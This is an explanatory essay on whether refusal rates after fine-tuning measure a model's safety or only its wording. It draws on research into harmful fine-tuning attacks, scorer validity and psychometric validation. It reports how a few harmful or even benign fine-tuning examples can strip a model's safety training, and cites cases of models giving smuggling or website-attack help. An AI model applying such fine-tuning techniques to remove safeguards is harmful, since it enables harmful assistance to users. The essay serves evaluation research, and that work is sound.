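# Whether refusal rates after fine-tuning measure safety or only the style of refusing

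## What does a refusal rate count, and why is it used after fine-tuning?

Developers build a large language model, a program that produces text, in stages. They first train it on billions of words to predict what comes next, which teaches it language and a great deal of knowledge, some of it dangerous. They then train it to behave as an assistant that follows most instructions and refuses some. The part of this second stage that deals with dangerous requests is called safety training, or safety alignment. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method, in which the developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a safe refusal and trains the model on the pairs, often with further training on human feedback. When this works, the model answers ordinary questions but responds to a request for bomb-making instructions with something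 like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, to adapt it to a task, a style or a user's own data. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its past contracts. Some developers publish the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can fine-tune it on their own computers. Others keep the parameters private but let customers fine-tune the model by uploading data through a programming interface. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, explained the risks of this arrangement in a brief for policymakers. Common fine-tuning methods adjust less than 1% of the parameters, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026).

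Customers fine-tune a model after its provider has trained it for safety. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), reports that providers usually do not repeat the safety training afterwards, because it would cost too much to do for every customer and might spoil the customisation. Someone therefore has to check whether the safety training survived, usually by sending the fine-tuned model a list of harmful requests and counting how many it still refuses.

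### The formula

The refusal rate is the share of test requests that a scorer counts as refused. The scorer is whatever labels the answers: a list of phrases to search for, a trained classifier, a general language model with written instructions (a "judge"), or a person. Many papers report the opposite measure, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests for which the scorer counts the answer as a success for the requester. The name comes from security testing, but tests after fine-tuning need not involve an attacker, and the model often receives the requests exactly as written.

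Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the simplest version as a mean of yes/no verdicts:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

Here $P_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ harmful requests, $R_i$ is the model's answer to it, and $J$ is the scorer's output, 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Their paper deals with attacks through prompts rather than fine-tuning, but the same arithmetic applies after fine-tuning.

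The meaning of ASR depends almost entirely on $J$. With a phrase list, $J$ is 1 exactly when the answer contains none of the phrases, so ASR equals one minus the refusal rate by definition. Volkov (2024) reports in *Badllama 3* that some authors publish one minus ASR as the attack refusal rate. He also warns that ASR measures whether a model attempts to reply, not the quality of the reply, so a model that outputs gibberish can have a high ASR.

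If $J$ is supposed to pick out harmful answers, the equality needs an assumption. Write $RR$ for the refusal rate by phrase matching. Let $S$ be the share of safe non-refusals, answers that do not refuse and give no harmful help, such as a warning, general information or a harmless alternative. Let $M$ be the share of mixed answers, which contain a refusal phrase and give harmful help anyway. The share of harmful answers $H$ is then

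$$H = (1 - RR) - S + M$$

One minus the refusal rate equals the harmful share only if $S$ and $M$ are equal. The natural way for that to happen is for both to be near zero, so that nearly every answer is either a clean refusal or real help with something harmful. Many test sets assume that $S$ is zero. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "refusal benchmarks" for lists of questions to which the only safe response is to refuse. On such a list $S$ is zero by definition, but whether it is zero in models' actual answers has to be measured.

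### How the count became the usual check

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues experimented on two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They assembled 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven categories from the companies' usage policies, partly from earlier collections of test prompts and partly with the help of language models. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that scored 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost under $0.20, raised that rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

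It is perhaps unsurprising that a model trained to give harmful answers gives them, though the low price of the training was surprising. The result that prompted a line of research came from harmless data. One pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and that of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly, a similar collection, produced somewhat smaller rises. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness, but they did not choose between these explanations.

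Their main measure was how harmful GPT-4 judged the answers to be. In an appendix, they compared GPT-4's verdicts with a refusal count based on a list of about fifty phrases, which Zou and colleagues had used earlier that year to score prompt-based attacks. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers containing none of these phrases rose from 11.2% to 44.6% after one pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset.

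Other groups found the same with other models and data. Fraser and colleagues' review includes a 2024 study by Lermen and Rogers-Smith in which models that had refused every unsafe instruction refused only about 1% after adversarial fine-tuning. In another study they review, fine-tuning on a set of school mathematics problems was enough to weaken Llama-2-7b-Chat. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* that about a hundred harmless examples can do severe damage. Fraser and colleagues also scored 150 checkpoints (saved copies of a model at one point in its training) on 440 unsafe requests, and the share of requests that the models fulfilled rose substantially for every pairing of model and dataset. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on the same questions but with answers it had written itself, the rise was much smaller. This suggests that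 the larger rise came from the answers in the original data rather than from the training process itself.

Because the finding was that models answered requests they had refused before fine-tuning, counting refusals was an obvious way to test whether a safer fine-tuning method works. Searching for refusal phrases also needs no human reader or second model, and it gives the same result every time on the same answers. In mid-2024, Volkov called attack success rate (ASR) the standard way to evaluate model safety, but counted eleven different versions of it in the literature. Six evaluations used a GPT judge, and two used phrase matching.

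Phrase matching is still in use. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the refusal detector from the 2023 benchmark's evaluation suite and counts an attack as successful whenever the answer contains none of about thirty patterns. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *GradShield* (2026) define attack success rate (ASR) the same way. *GradShield*'s published list has eighteen entries, including "do not". A plain search for that string would count bomb-making instructions as a refusal if one step began "do not overheat".

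Few of these authors rely on the count alone. The last two papers add a 1-to-5 harm rating, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports ASR, refusal and harm in separate columns. In the wider literature, Vishnubhotla and colleagues write that researchers generally treat safety as refusal but have begun to count helpful, harmless answers as safe. Chouldechova and colleagues observe much the same in studies of prompt attacks.

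### Two readings of the number

Suppose a fine-tuned model refuses 90% of harmful requests, as it did before. On one reading, the score tracks a safe disposition, meaning a stable tendency not to give harmful help across wordings, formats and settings. Developers trained the model to withhold harmful help by refusing, so if it stops refusing, it has probably stopped withholding that help. The 2023 data lend this some support. After one, three and five passes of Alpaca, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers without a refusal phrase was 44.6%, 37.9% and 37.3%, and the share that GPT-4 scored 5 was 31.8%, 27.3% and 23.0%. Both shares jumped from their starting values and then fell somewhat with more passes. The phrase list would have been good enough for someone who only wanted to know whether a training run did serious damage.

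The refusal rate can also be read as a measure of refusal style, meaning whether an answer contains an apology, a stock phrase or a warning, regardless of what else it says. Fine-tuning on thousands of direct answers may well change how a model opens its answers. If the model stopped apologising but still left out the dangerous content, its refusal rate would fall with no change in harm. Harm could also grow while the refusal rate held steady, if the model kept apologising but then gave the dangerous content anyway. Akram and colleagues saw a hint of such a split when they compared defences against harmful fine-tuning. The defence with the lowest score on OpenAI's moderation tool (0.315) was not the one that kept the most refusals (50%). They used ten prompts and a single run per setting, and they present the pattern only as an observation.

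A refusal rate after fine-tuning may partly reflect safety and partly reflect the style of refusing, in proportions that vary with the model and the training data. The rate alone cannot show how much it reflects each, because any value is compatible with either reading. Distinguishing them requires other measurements and some theory of what makes a measurement valid.

### Three things that go by the name of style

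"Style" also needs some care, because people use the word for features of the request, of the answer and of the scoring.

Whether a model refuses can depend on how the request is worded. A user can ask for the same harmful thing in slang, in formal prose or with an emotional appeal. SORRY-Bench, the benchmark that Fraser and colleagues used, includes such rephrasings, but they tested only the plain versions. Trigger words such as "kill" or "bomb" can also make a harmless request sound harmful. A model that reacts to those words will refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. This is called over-refusal, and a refusal rate computed only on harmful requests cannot detect it, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

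The wording of the answer is what "refusal style" means here.

Features of an answer that don't look like a refusal can also affect how it is scored. Qi and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how to smuggle illegal substances onto commercial flights. The fine-tuned model restates the question and goes on to explain, with no apology or warning in the opening. But the restated question contains the word "illegal", which was on the phrase list, so the answer was scored as safe. A judge would not make this mistake, though it may make others.

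### A worked example

Two hypothetical models receive the same 100 harmful requests. Model A refuses 60, answers 35 safely without refusing, and gives harmful help on 5. Model B opens 95 of its answers with a refusal phrase, but it gives harmful help in 30 of those and in all 5 of the others.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and nothing harmful | 60 | 65 |
| Safe non-refusal | 35 | 0 |
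| Refusal phrase, then harmful help | 0 | 30 |
| Harmful help with no refusal phrase | 5 | 5 |
| ASR by phrase matching | 40% | 5% |
| True harmful share | 5% | 35% |

Model B gives harmful help seven times as often as Model A, but phrase matching makes Model A look eight times as dangerous. The formula above gives $H = 0.40 - 0.35 + 0 = 0.05$ for Model A and $H = 0.05 - 0 + 0.30 = 0.35$ for Model B. Safe non-refusals push the phrase-based ASR too high and mixed answers push it too low, so a comparison can overstate one model's harm while understating the other's.

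The numbers are made up, but both kinds of answer exist. One of the fine-tuned models in the 2023 study was asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, and wrote one concluding that there is no strong evidence of a link. The article contained none of the listed refusal phrases, so it counted as a successful attack. GPT-4 gave it a 1, the safest score, and the human readers agreed more with GPT-4 than with the list. In the opposite case, a model gave detailed instructions for knocking a company's website offline but added at the end that doing so is illegal and unethical, so the answer counted as safe under the list.

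In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests with both a list of refusal patterns and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 answers. In 92% of these, or nearly 10% of the whole set, the answer matched no refusal pattern but Llama Guard rated it safe, as with Model A. The rest, under 1% of the set, matched a refusal pattern but were rated unsafe, as with Model B. Llama Guard also makes mistakes, so these are estimates. Still, they suggest that in experiments like theirs a phrase list errs mostly by making models look less safe than they are. Lee and colleagues decline to infer either score from the other.

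The phrase count can also understate harm, so it can't be treated as a cautious upper limit. In the 2023 figures, after one pass over Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's phrase-based ASR was 13 points above the share of answers that GPT-4 scored 5, the highest harm score, though some of that gap must be answers with middling scores. After training on ten harmful examples, the phrase-based ASR was 12 points below that share, 77.0% against 88.8%, so at least 11.8% of answers must have contained a listed phrase and still scored 5.

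## What would show that a refusal rate measures a safe disposition?

Psychologists had much the same problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence. An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle can later check whether the high scorers became good workers. Good work is the criterion, the outcome the employer cares about, and the puzzle is useful if it predicts that outcome. Anxiety has no such criterion, because no single behaviour amounts to being anxious. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out how a researcher could defend a test that has no criterion.

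"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that people are assumed to have and that a test is assumed to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects the concept its users say it measures. It needs to be examined whenever no criterion or defined set of test questions fully captures the attribute. A safe disposition is a construct in this sense because it covers more wordings, formats and settings than any list of test requests could include.

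Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might instead pick out students with academic ambitions, who mind failing. If it does, a threat to the students' money should give a different result, and the scores should correlate with career aims. If the test measures anxiety, people who live with the high scorers should rate them as tense. Researchers check such predictions one by one, and a construct such as anxiety is justified by connecting many of them. Cronbach and Meehl called this web of connections a nomological network. Researchers validate a particular inference from the score, so the same test can support some inferences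 and fail to support others.

Cronbach and Meehl noted that some coaching improves a pupil's thinking, so that test scores and schoolwork rise together, while other coaching improves only test-taking. A test whose scores rise under the second kind is a poor measure of thinking. Safety training is a kind of coaching in refusal, and later fine-tuning can undo it. In both cases, one has to check whether behaviour outside the test changes along with the score. Cronbach and Meehl thought that deliberately changing something and testing again was more powerful than retesting people after whatever had happened to them in the meantime, and fine-tuning makes such experiments easy to run.

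### Does a provider need the disposition at all?

Spiker and McCandless, the psychologists whom Cronbach and Meehl answer, thought validation was unnecessary and wanted to replace it with a record of how strongly each test predicts other things that people can observe. A model provider could make the same argument about refusals. Suppose it has a fixed set of 500 requests that have embarrassed it in the past, and it only wants its customers' fine-tuned models to answer fewer of them. It then needs a scorer that can tell an answer from a refusal, but the count doesn't have to indicate a hidden disposition. For that purpose the argument is correct, whatever anyone discovers about the model's inner workings.

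A refusal count from 500 test requests is not enough on its own to predict how a model will respond to real users. They send different requests, in other languages, halfway through long conversations, or to a model that can run code and send email. Cronbach and Meehl described a similar problem for counsellors, who have to forecast how a client will behave in situations where nobody has checked whether the test predicts behaviour. A counsellor can do that only through a general attribute, such as anxiety. Someone who concludes from a refusal rate that a fine-tuning method "preserves safety" is making the same kind of forecast.

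If the 500 requests were a random sample of what users send, the provider could still use ordinary statistics to generalise from them, without appealing to a disposition. But researchers usually write or collect test requests rather than sampling them from traffic, and customers fine-tune a model to use it somewhere new. Without a random sample, the only reason to expect the same behaviour on other requests is that something stable in the model produces it.

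The physicist Percy Bridgman held in 1927 that different measuring procedures define different concepts, which should strictly have different names. On this strict version of the operational view, the eleven versions of attack success rate (ASR) that Volkov counted would be eleven concepts, and nobody could say that one of them had scored an answer wrongly. But people who compare a phrase list with a judge do want to say that, and they can only do so if both methods are meant to measure the same thing, which neither method defines.

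### Correlation or cause

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected the idea that validity lies in a web of correlations. They held that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. This definition is simpler than the 1955 account but in one way harder to satisfy. If a fine-tuning run reduced a model's apologies and, separately, its caution, the number of apologies would correlate with caution across many checkpoints, even though caution had no effect on the number. Under the causal definition, counting apologies would not be a valid measure of caution. Borsboom and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to study how an attribute produces a score, and to stop looking for validity in the attribute's relations with other attributes.

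Researchers can look for evidence on the existence condition. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could account for models' scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests included in Stanford's HELM Safety suite. They had results for 81 models on 398 requests. If a single tendency explained the scores, a model's position on one scale and the difficulty of each request should be enough to predict which requests the model passed. They hid a fifth of the results, fitted statistical models with one or several scales to the rest, and compared the predictions by log-loss, which is lower for better predictions. The best single scale scored 0.322. Three scales, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, scored 0.258.

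The copyright requests are an obvious possible explanation, since reproducing a text depends largely on having memorised it. Stewart and colleagues ran a new comparison without them. Two scales still did better than one (0.278 to 0.293), but the gap was much smaller. In the three-scale model, the tendencies to refuse direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.785. A HarmBench score therefore mixes several things, but a model that refuses direct requests usually refuses them inside a scenario too. This result is compatible with seeing a safe disposition as a family of closely related tendencies. However, Stewart and colleagues did not test whether any of these tendencies causes the scores, and they used two language models to do the scoring. They also compared models from different developers, and the differences between those models need not match the changes that occur when a customer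 fine-tunes one of them.

Correlations are still useful evidence under the causal definition. If a score does not correlate with other good measures of a disposition, the disposition probably does not cause the score. A correlation is weaker evidence that the disposition does cause it, because something else could cause both the score and the other measures.

### From a safety goal to a success rate

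Chouldechova and colleagues apply measurement theory to attack success rates (ASRs). In their framework, an evaluator starts with a goal, such as finding out whether a system is safe against people who want harmful help. This goal is too vague to measure, so the evaluator turns it into a probabilistic threat model, which consists of a criterion $s$ for what truly counts as a harmful answer, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack. Together these define $\alpha$, the probability that a request from the distribution gets a truly harmful answer. The evaluator then obtains an observed ASR by running a test that uses a finite list of requests in place of the distribution and an imperfect scorer in place of $s$.

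The observed ASR is an estimate of $\alpha$, which is itself someone's interpretation of "safe". Either the estimate or the interpretation can be wrong. To illustrate a bad interpretation, Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining an undesirable answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A scorer could apply that definition with perfect accuracy, and the result would have nothing to do with safety. Refusal is a far better criterion, but even a perfect refusal detector would only eliminate errors in counting refusals, without showing whether refusals were the right thing to count.

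The paper gives two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of two ASRs meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate, for example, would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR is a good estimate of its own underlying quantity, $\alpha$. The paper leaves fine-tuning attacks aside, so applying these conditions to a parent model and its fine-tuned checkpoint extends the argument. The extension seems fairly safe, since it still involves comparing two rates and the quantities they estimate.

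It is easy to violate conceptual coherence by accident, by sampling one side of a comparison more than the other. In one published comparison of attacks, the researchers took up to 392 answers per request for their own method and one for its rival, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. A request that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama-2-7b-Chat fifty times each with no attack, at a setting that makes its answers highly random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Sampling a checkpoint repeatedly and its parent once would make the checkpoint look much less safe, even if the two models were identical.

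The list of requests can also spoil the comparison. Those 160 requests came from an earlier study and were all meant to break a provider's usage policy. One is a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A model that becomes more forthcoming after fine-tuning will answer more of these requests, so its refusal rate will fall for reasons that have little to do with harm.

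Scoring errors matter most when they differ between the two models. Let TPR be the share of truly harmful answers that the scorer flags as harmful, and FPR the share of other answers that it flags wrongly. Then the expected rate is

$$E[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the scorer judges about 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the expected attack success rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other. These figures imply that the scorer has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 on the first system, and rates of 0.76 and 0.16 on the second.

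For a phrase list, this formula is the earlier identity in another form. The term $\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$ is $S$, the share of safe non-refusals, and $(1-\text{TPR})\cdot\alpha$ is $M$, the share of mixed answers. Fine-tuning changes how a model writes, so both error rates can easily differ between the parent and the checkpoint. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a scorer's accuracy separately for each system, which after fine-tuning would mean for each checkpoint.

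### Separating traits from methods

Psychologists have a design for detecting when a score reflects the method of measurement. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes every test as a "trait-method unit", a combination of a trait and a method that both affect people's scores. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have captured mostly whether classmates thought well of a child in general.

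A method effect is agreement that comes from a shared way of measuring. To expose it, a researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and tabulates all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix. Convergent validity means that different methods agree about the same trait, and discriminant validity means that measures of different traits can diverge. Campbell and Fiske thought that a new measure needs both, and noted that researchers had discarded tests for agreeing too well with tests of something else. Marsh and colleagues noted in 2026 that researchers still cite the design heavily.

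When this design is applied to fine-tuning, checkpoints take the place of the people in the study, and each checkpoint is measured by its change in score from its parent model. The two traits are refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Scoring both as refusals helps, because anything that strips refusal wording from all answers then lowers both scores. The three methods are phrase matching, a judge, and choices in a task. In the task, the model does a job with software tools, and its score depends on whether it leaves a harmful step undone, regardless of what it writes about that step. The harmless counterpart is a step that only looks alarming, such as killing a frozen process.

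Two traits by three methods give six change scores and fifteen correlations between them. Campbell and Fiske had four criteria for reading such a matrix:

1. Correlations between different measures of the same trait should be clearly above zero and large enough to take seriously. If phrase matching shows a large loss of refusals in a checkpoint, its choices in tasks should show one too.
2. Each of those correlations should exceed the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method, such as harmful requests by phrase matching and harmless requests by task choices.
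3. It should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. If phrase matching on harmful requests agrees better with phrase matching on harmless requests than with task choices on harmful ones, the method is doing most of the work.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods one uses.

The first criterion tests convergent validity, and the other three test discriminant validity. The fourth tests little when there are only two traits, because a pattern needs more than one relationship. Adding a third trait, perhaps accuracy on ordinary questions, would fix that. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests of personality and ability usually failed the third criterion.

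The methods also have to be different enough. Campbell and Fiske saw reliability and validity as two ends of a scale. Reliability is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. A phrase list and a judge are different programs, but they score the same answers, so their agreement falls somewhere in the middle. Agreement between two judges scoring the same answers would be close to the reliability end. Task choices are meant to provide a method that does not depend on wording.

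In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used the same ideas to compare existing benchmarks. They had to adapt the ideas because nobody had designed those benchmarks to measure every concept with every method. This is easier in a fine-tuning study, where the researcher can run every method on every checkpoint.

### A worked model

A small model shows what the matrix can reveal. Write each change score as

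$$X = \lambda T + \gamma M + e$$

where $T$ is the change in the trait, $M$ is the effect of the method and $e$ is noise. Suppose that every variable has mean 0 and variance 1, apart from the noise, which takes up whatever variance remains. Suppose also that the traits are unrelated to each other, that the methods are too, and that neither has anything to do with the other or with the noise. Two scores can then correlate only through what they share. If they share a trait, the correlation is $\lambda^2$. If they share a method, it is $\gamma^2$. If they share neither, it is zero.

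Let $\lambda$ be 0.8 and $\gamma$ be 0.4. These numbers are invented, like the others in this model. The trait then accounts for 64% of the variance in each score, the method for 16% and noise for 20%.

| Pair of change scores | Number of pairs | Trait dominates (λ = 0.8, γ = 0.4) | Method dominates (λ = 0.4, γ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 6 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Different traits, same method | 3 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
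| Different traits, different methods | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ swaps the results. Someone who had only phrase matching on harmful requests could not tell which case applied.

What counts as a trait depends partly on what the researcher wants to know. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that a habit of agreeing with every statement is a nuisance on one questionnaire and the thing being studied on another. A company that cares about its chatbot's tone could reasonably treat apologising as the trait and the harmfulness of the request as the nuisance.

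### When the traits are related

In practice, refusals of harmful and harmless requests probably do move together. Training on thousands of direct answers may make a model readier to do whatever users ask. That would be a real change in the model, but in the matrix it could look like a method effect. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two traits and $\phi$ the correlation between any two methods. The three kinds of correlation become

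$$\begin{aligned}
\text{same trait, different methods:} &\quad \lambda^2 + \gamma^2\phi\\
\text{different traits, same method:} &\quad \lambda^2\rho + \gamma^2\\
\text{different traits, different methods:} &\quad \lambda^2\rho + \gamma^2\phi
\end{aligned}$$

If $\lambda^2$ stays at 0.64 and $\gamma^2$ at 0.16, the traits correlate at 0.5, and the methods are unrelated, the correlations are 0.64, 0.48 and 0.32. The same three correlations result when the traits are unrelated, $\lambda^2$ is 0.32, $\gamma^2$ is 0.48, and the methods correlate at two-thirds because they are all sensitive to wording. The matrices are identical even though the trait accounts for twice as much of each score in the first case.

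Subtraction recovers only $\lambda^2(1-\rho)$, which is 0.32 in both cases, and $\gamma^2(1-\phi)$, which is 0.16 in both. Campbell and Fiske made a similar point when they wrote that researchers can perhaps hope only for relative validity, meaning evidence of trait-specific variance beyond what the methods share. They recommended finding less related traits and more different methods. Task choices can help distinguish the two cases here. Suppose that in the case with related methods only the phrase list and the judge react to wording. The correlation between phrase matching and task choices on harmful requests would then fall to 0.32, but it would stay at 0.64 in the case with related traits.

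If the two methods do not agree as expected, Campbell and Fiske offer three possible explanations. Both methods may be poor, one of them may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. In the third case, refusing in a chat and leaving a harmful step undone in a task might be separate tendencies. That would be an important finding, because a safe disposition is supposed to hold across settings.

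A real matrix would also have practical problems. Correlations shrink when scores vary little, and the models that Stewart and colleagues studied passed 92% to 94% of the items on three of the four relevant HELM datasets. The amount of training may move every score at once, so the checkpoints should differ in training data as well as length of training. The correlations also would not change if a phrase list overstated every checkpoint's rise in harm by the same 13 points. Good correlations would therefore let a researcher say that one checkpoint had lost more of its safe disposition than another, but not how often either gives harmful help.

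Researchers can also estimate what share of the variance in refusal rates reflects a safe disposition, instead of seeking a yes-or-no verdict. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 16% of the test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) reflects something other than creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that needs creativity, then creativity tentatively accounts for at least 36%, which leaves a range from 36% to 84%. For refusals, a count of apologies in ordinary answers could replace the arithmetic measure, and task choices could replace the laboratory task. The upper limit would not hold if the training itself tied apologies to caution, which it might.

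### What each reading predicts

The two readings of a refusal rate lead to different expectations about fine-tuned checkpoints.

| What one could observe | If the rate tracks a safe disposition | If the rate tracks refusal style |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other methods | Harmful help increases where refusals fall, in tasks as well as in chat | Agreement weakens as methods depend less on wording |
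| Answers that no longer refuse | Most give harmful help | Many are safe non-refusals |
| Answers that still contain a refusal | Very few give harmful help | A fair number go on to help |
| Refusals of harmless requests | They can hold steady while refusals of harmful requests fall | Both fall together, above all under phrase matching |
| Training that changes only the phrasing of refusals | The rate hardly moves | The rate moves and the harm does not |
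| Training that brings refusals back | Harmful help falls in other settings too | Harmful help falls little, or not at all |
| Activity inside the model | Whatever leads the model to withhold help changes along with the rate | It persists, and mainly the form of the answer changes |

Some results would favour neither side. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests might fall together because the model has become more compliant in general, as in the case with related traits. If refusals disappear when users put the same requests into slang, that is evidence against a stable disposition, but it doesn't show that the refusals were only a matter of style, since the original ones may have withheld real help.

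Training a model to refuse without apologising or using any other stock phrase will lower a phrase-based refusal rate, but this shows only that the count responds to style. If a law firm fine-tunes a model on its contracts and the refusal rate falls by thirty points, the drop could still have come from a change in what the model is willing to help with. To find out, someone has to read the answers that no longer count as refusals and judge how many of them gave harmful help.

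## Do scorers judge the harm in an answer or its wording?

A single comparison of fine-tuned models can produce tens of thousands of answers, so researchers rarely read them all. They use a scorer instead, and often leave it to decide what counts as harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of testing a model by trying to get harmful answers out of it. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the scoring model. Thirty-nine papers used trained classifiers, 35 used judges, 14 used phrase lists and 13 used human annotators, and many combined these methods.

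### What the scorers read

Scoring with a phrase list involves searching the answer for set phrases, without considering the request. Wan and colleagues used a list of 37 entries. Some are obvious refusals, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but others, such as "never", "is not" and "Hello!", could easily appear in a helpful answer.

A refusal classifier is a model that labels whether an answer refuses, whatever words it uses, so it can recognise refusals whose phrasing isn't on a list. But the label doesn't measure harm. The classifier will correctly label a safe answer that doesn't refuse as "not refused", and a researcher who reads that label as "harmful" will be mistaken.

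Harm classifiers are trained to label content as safe or unsafe, but they differ in their inputs. Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier both receive the request and the answer. The HarmBench classifier labels whether the answer is an unambiguous example of the requested behaviour. OpenAI's moderation tool receives only the answer, so it can flag a refusal for mentioning a bomb. It also has no category for misinformation. Wan and colleagues also tried a toxicity classifier, but dropped it after it flagged three of 1,040 answers, none of which the human annotator had labelled harmful. Most of the harmful answers gave their instructions in civil language.

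Judges are the most flexible scorers, because anyone can rewrite their instructions. With one prompt in the comparison, the judge rates harm from 1 to 5 without seeing the user's request. With another, the judge sees the request and counts only unambiguous examples of the behaviour, not answers that only discuss it. A paper could describe either setup as "GPT-4o as a judge".

| Scorer | Input | Output | Safe non-refusal | Refusal phrase, then help | Useless answer |
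|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | Answer | Yes or no | Wrongly counts as harmful | Wrongly counts as safe | Counts as harmful |
| Refusal classifier | Answer, usually with request | Refused or not | "Not refused", easily misread as harmful | Wrong if the opening decides the label | "Not refused", easily misread as harmful |
| Harm classifier | Answer, often with request | Safe or unsafe, or a risk score | Usually right, but an alarming topic can cause a false alarm | Usually right, but style can hide the help | Can count as harmful if it sounds harmful |
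| Judge | Instructions and answer, usually with request | Yes or no, or a rating | Depends on whether the instructions separate discussing from helping | Can be too lenient because of the apology | Depends on whether the instructions mention usefulness |

### Scoring usefulness as well as refusal

A model can stop refusing and still give answers that wouldn't help a criminal. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) noticed that many papers reported success rates near 100% for prompt attacks that often produced vacuous answers. One earlier paper printed the beginning of a GPT-4 answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the full answers contained nothing anyone could act on.

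Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, was an early attempt to score how useful an answer is to the person asking. A judge decides whether the answer refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. Both ratings run from 1 to 5 and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

StrongREJECT gives a refusal 0 whatever its ratings. An answer that does not refuse, with 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63. In one of the paper's examples, the answer opens with a villain's laugh and some swearing, then only breaks the user's question into fragments. StrongREJECT gave it 0, while a GPT-4 judge and OpenAI's moderation tool both scored it as a complete success for the requester.

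To check the scorers, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers and took the median rating, also on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, phrase matching overstated harm by 0.48, and a judge that checked only for refusals overstated it by 0.35. The GPT-4 judge from the 2023 fine-tuning study by Qi and colleagues overstated it by 0.21, while the moderation tool understated it by 0.16. Both versions of StrongREJECT were within about 0.02 of the human ratings. Phrase matching also tended to reverse the human ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a rank correlation of −0.39.

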